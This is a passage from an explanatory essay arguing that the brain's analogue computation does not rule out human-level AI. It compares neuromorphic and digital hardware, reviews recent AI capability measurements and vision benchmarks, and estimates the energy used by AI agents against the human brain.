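Comparisons between complete chips also suggest a modest advantage for analogue circuits. According to *Dynamic Power Management for Neuromorphic Many-Core Systems* (2019), custom digital chips and analogue chips are within an order of magnitude of each other in energy used per synaptic event. Systems built from programmable processors, such as SpiNNaker, use 100 to 1,000 times more. Specialisation therefore seems to matter more than whether the circuits are analogue.

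### Why the largest machines are digital

Two of the largest neuromorphic systems, Intel's Hala Point and Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, are both digital. Hala Point, announced in April 2024, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws a maximum of 2,600 watts. Darwin Monkey, presented in August 2025, has 960 Darwin3 chips, supports more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses, and typically draws about 2,000 watts. A single BrainScaleS-1 system, which uses analogue circuits for its neurons, has room for about 200,000 of them.

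Neuron counts overstate how close these machines are to a brain. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, compared with thousands in the cortex. A low estimate for the human brain is 100 trillion synapses. Holding that many would take about 780 Hala Points, which could draw 2 megawatts, excluding the links between them. That is about 100,000 times the brain's power, but the number of machines needed grows only in proportion to the number of synapses.

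Engineers choose digital circuits for large systems partly because no two manufactured analogue components are exactly alike. Each neuron on the Pong chip has 18 adjustable settings, and the team had to calibrate the neurons one by one to bring their time constants within 5% of the target. A machine with as many such neurons as Hala Point would have about 20 billion settings. Without calibrated time constants, the network still learned, but it caught the ball from 80% of positions instead of 93%.

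Learning can compensate for differences between circuits, but it ties the trained network to one device, as in Hinton's mortal computation. Wunderlich and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning a trained network's neurons to different circuits on the same chip. The share of positions from which the network could catch the ball fell from 85% to 47%, then rose to 81% after another 50,000 rounds of learning. Retraining took under half a minute for 32 neurons, but it would be a serious obstacle to copying a large network onto thousands of chips.

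Analogue memory also changes over time. Ulmann and colleagues note that weights stored as conductances can drift during operation, so a network may need periodic retraining or recalibration. The Peking University chip uses this drift, but only because its designers learned to control it. Another drawback is the energy needed for extra analogue precision, which Sarpeshkar calculated.

If one layer of a network is analogue and the next stage is digital, a converter has to measure every output and turn it into a number. This conversion can take more energy and chip area than the analogue calculation it follows, a problem Ulmann and colleagues call the "ADC wall" (ADC stands for analogue-to-digital converter). Keeping the signal analogue through many layers avoids these conversions but lets noise build up.

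Digital chips can also reuse one circuit for many neurons. TrueNorth uses each neuron circuit for 256 neurons, one after another, within a single time step. A capacitor can hold only one neuron's voltage, so an analogue chip needs a separate circuit for each neuron, even when most neurons are silent. Fixed wiring also makes large analogue networks less flexible. Schmidt and colleagues had to leave some connections out of even their reduced microcircuit because they couldn't route them.

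### How the gap changes with size

Wunderlich and colleagues expected their chip's advantage to grow with larger networks, because the software's calculations for learning increase with the number of synapses, and so roughly with the square of the number of neurons. But the chip needs a circuit for each synapse, so its hardware grows at the same rate. The chip's speed advantage may therefore grow polynomially with network size, while its advantage in hardware multiplied by time stays about the same.

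The measurements at 32 and 7,712 neurons show no sign that the analogue hardware's speed advantage grows exponentially with network size. If the advantage doubled with every 100 extra neurons, it would have grown about 10^23-fold between those two sizes. But the chip's neurons were 5 to 20 times as fast as a processor core's in the small network, and BrainScaleS-1 was 8.5 times as fast as the FPGAs in the larger one. The digital machines in the two comparisons are very different, but not different enough to hide a factor of 10^23. If the advantage doubled with every 10,000 extra neurons, however, it would have grown by only 70%, too little to detect with these measurements.

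Digital simulations cover much larger networks. In runs on LineShine, the processor time for simple neurons grew almost in proportion to their number, up to 86 billion. An analogue machine also needs at least one circuit per neuron. For simple models at ordinary precision, the measurements therefore fit a digital overhead that is a constant factor and doesn't grow with the size of the network. This factor is large for energy, but much smaller when the best analogue and digital chips are compared.

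Nobody has run an analogue network with millions of neurons and thousands of synapses per neuron, so there is no direct comparison with digital simulation at that size. The benchmarks also don't test whether the resources a digital simulation needs grow exponentially with precision. They measure firing rates and success at a game, not whether a voltage is correct to 100 bits. A chip whose time constants are off by up to 5% couldn't produce a voltage that accurate for a digital computer to match.

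## Does the argument limit what AI can do?

Brain simulations and neuromorphic chips show what it takes to imitate neurons. Some people go a step further and conclude that no digital computer will match human abilities. Nicolelis did so when he told *Folha de São Paulo* that binary code cannot compute intelligence. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. A digital computer cannot feasibly simulate a brain.
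2. A digital computer can match the brain's abilities only by simulating a brain.
3. Therefore no digital computer can feasibly match the brain's abilities.

People who argue this way rarely state the second premise, and nothing about voltages, noise or chaos supports it. Those facts show how hard it is to reproduce one mechanism, but other mechanisms may produce the same ability. For example, soap films can find short road networks, but a program can look for them without simulating soap films.

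A weaker premise is that some abilities require simulating a brain. That is harder to rule out, but anyone who relies on it has to say which abilities, as Byrnes asked Heninger to do. Penrose named mathematical understanding. Digital computers now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. This makes mathematics a poor example of something that only brains can do in practice, though it doesn't refute Penrose's argument, which is about what any fixed set of rules can prove.

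The leading AI systems don't simulate biological neurons. A language model is an artificial neural network that turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers to calculate a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Its designers borrowed the idea of weighted connections from the brain, but the model has no membrane voltages, ion channels or spikes. Its weights come from training, mostly on text, not from measurements of brain tissue.

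### Heninger's forecast

Heninger's 2023 post for AI Impacts is more careful than the three-step argument. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the song title "Anything You Can Do I Can Do Better", and calls it "extraordinarily difficult or impossible", though more plausible than whole brain emulation. He says an exact model of a human would be sufficient for AGI but doesn't say it is necessary, so if emulation is impossible, that would rule out only one way to achieve AGI.

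Most of his case against AGI rests instead on the claim that people do and create things that aren't well-specified tasks. He lists three abilities he thinks are particularly hard for AI: choosing one's own end goals, creating new kinds of options instead of recombining old ones, and responding well to completely novel situations. He doesn't explain why analogue physics would help with any of them. He also allows that AI might become superhuman at every well-specified task, so high scores on tests with clear answers don't refute him.

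Some of his other expectations are easier to check. He thought AI would probably take a long time to cross the range of human ability in any one skill, since it had taken decades in the tasks where computers were already superhuman. He also asked when training a system to mimic people could make it better than people.

### The record in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match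 or beat the skilled people METR tested. Models are crossing the human range on these tasks faster than Heninger expected.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their exact values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of a reanalysis. But a systematic error in the human task times, as large as the usual difference between people, could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

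AI does less well on everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks they were given without human help, up from 23% in March, with task length measured by how long a person would take. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

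In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such figures contradict the forecasts people draw from METR's chart. His comparison implies that OpenAI's agents can handle internal tasks of only about 12 minutes if they have to succeed 80% of the time. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

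The most striking results are in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts", October 2026). In November, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

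These proofs also help answer Heninger's question about mimicry, because nobody could have trained a model to copy a proof that no person had written. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones, so the model can go beyond the human examples it started from.

It is harder to compare the record with Heninger's three difficult abilities:

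- Choosing end goals has no agreed test, and Heninger himself doubts that people would want powerful AI to do it.
- Creativity is hard to score. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI.
- For novel situations, the closest test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the result depended on the software connecting the model to the games.

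Heninger's doubts look strongest on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Failures that look like hardware limits

Vision may be the most promising place to look for an advantage of brains over AI, because people see without effort and AI still makes odd mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), the Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted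 objects.

Overall, the best models did at least as well as people. The top five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, while people were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 original questions from which the rest were adapted. Kelly and colleagues chose the questions partly because models got them wrong, and removed questions that too many people got wrong. Both choices make the models look worse relative to people than they would on a random sample.

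Models did less well when they had to be right every time. For each group of four similar questions, Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would answer all four correctly on four tries each. The top five models averaged 85.8%. People didn't take this version of the test. If someone with 90.8% accuracy made mistakes at random, the chance of getting all 16 answers right would be 0.908^16, or about 21%. The real figure would probably be higher, because mistakes cluster on particular questions. The same calculation for the best model gives 70%, but it scored 92.4%.

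Other tests show a clearer human lead. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine scattered visual cues into a whole. Seven people averaged 66%, while no model had a median score above about 8% across the 12 types of task. But the best model beat people on one type, 88% to 71%.

On Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score rose with more reasoning effort from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. The extra digital computation mostly goes into reasoning about an image and may not improve how the model represents it, so the small gain doesn't necessarily mean that vision needs a different kind of machine.

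Differences between models are better evidence about the cause. On the vision questions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31% for consistency, its successor Fable 5.2 scored 62%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90%. All three run on digital chips, so digital hardware can't have limited Fable 5.1 to 31%.

If digital hardware were the cause, different models should also tend to fail on the same images. The evidence on this is mixed. *Humanity's First Exam* includes one question that 15 of the 18 models got wrong at least once, though nearly all of them could answer three close variants. In *HumanVQA* (2026), by contrast, there were only two questions, out of 518 that people found easy, that at least nine of eleven strong models failed. Shared failures could also result from the models' similar designs and training.

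Training also explains much of the gap between models' abilities in mathematics and in judgement, for which they use the same kind of chip. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that faster progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works well in those fields because software can check answers automatically, which is harder to do for judgement.

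### Ganguli's three gaps

Surya Ganguli, who works on both neuroscience and AI, makes the best general case that brains are still ahead. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (*Daedalus*, 2026), Ganguli says that brains lead by many orders of magnitude in data efficiency, energy efficiency and robustness.

Large language models train on about 10 trillion words, whereas a person encounters about 100 million, a hundred thousand times fewer. Ganguli suggests that children learn more from less data because adults teach them things in a sensible order and because children run their own experiments. A digital system could in principle copy both ways of learning.

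His main example of poor robustness is that a change too small for a person to notice can completely fool an image classifier. He hopes systems that learn more like brains will be less fragile, but he doesn't trace the problem to digital arithmetic.

Energy is the only gap he links to hardware. He says the fault "may lie in the very choice of digital computation itself", because fast and reliable switching takes energy, while the brain works with slow and unreliable parts. He compares the brain's 20 watts with the tens of megawatts used to train a language model, about a million times as much.

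That comparison is of power. Total energy also depends on duration, and training is much shorter than childhood. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in twenty years. If training draws 20 megawatts for 100 days (an assumed length), it uses 48 million kilowatt-hours, about 14,000 times as much. One trained model can then serve millions of people.

Nobody has traced any of the three gaps in ability or efficiency specifically to the lack of analogue computation. To do that, researchers could run the same network on analogue and digital hardware and look for an advantage that the digital version couldn't reproduce. The Pong experiment came close, but the digital version could also learn the game once it had artificial noise.

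### A day's work in kilowatt-hours

A person's brain uses 20 watts × 8 hours, or 0.16 kilowatt-hours, in a working day. OpenAI hasn't said how much energy its agents use, but its figures for spending allow a rough estimate. In October, the median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. Dividing one by the other gives about $420 for eight hours of an agent's work. (This is crude, because the first figure is a median and the second an average.)

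The table assumes that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and that an agent takes as long as a person to do an eight-hour task. The first row treats the whole price as electricity, which gives a rough upper limit. The price also has to cover chips, buildings and staff, so the other rows assume that electricity makes up a tenth of it.

| Assumption | Agent (kWh) | Person (kWh) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
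| The whole price pays for electricity | 4,200 | 0.16 | 26,000 |
| A tenth of the price pays for electricity | 420 | 0.16 | 2,600 |
| The same, with 35% of attempts succeeding | 1,200 | 0.16 | 7,500 |
| The same, counting the person's whole body for 24 hours | 1,200 | 2.4 | 500 |

The third row uses OpenAI's success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks, on the assumption that a failed task can be retried with the same chance of success. The last row uses 100 watts for the body, since the brain uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy. None of the rows includes the energy for training the model or educating the person.

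On these assumptions, the brain uses thousands of times less energy than the agent. Analogue physics can explain only part of that difference, since the best custom digital chips are within about a factor of ten of analogue chips in energy per synaptic event. Much of the rest probably comes from moving data and from the large number of calculations a language model makes.

### Which uses of the argument survive?

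The argument is strongest against copying a particular brain. Chaos and noise prevent any copy, whether it runs on a computer or is made of living tissue, from matching the original's every spike. If the copy only has to reproduce the person's typical behaviour, the main obstacle so far is missing data about the brain.

Only the argument's point about energy still counts against cheap human-level AI. A several-thousandfold gap in energy use matters a great deal for planning power stations, but the 1,200 kilowatt-hours in the table cost about $120, probably less than an OpenAI researcher earns in a day. The gap therefore doesn't by itself make AI more expensive than people, and better chips and more efficient models could narrow it.

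The argument fails as a case against human-level AI in general because it depends on the unsupported premise that a computer has to simulate a brain to match its abilities. There are still reasons to doubt that AI will soon do everything people can, such as its poor judgement and unreliable vision, but they don't depend on the brain being analogue.
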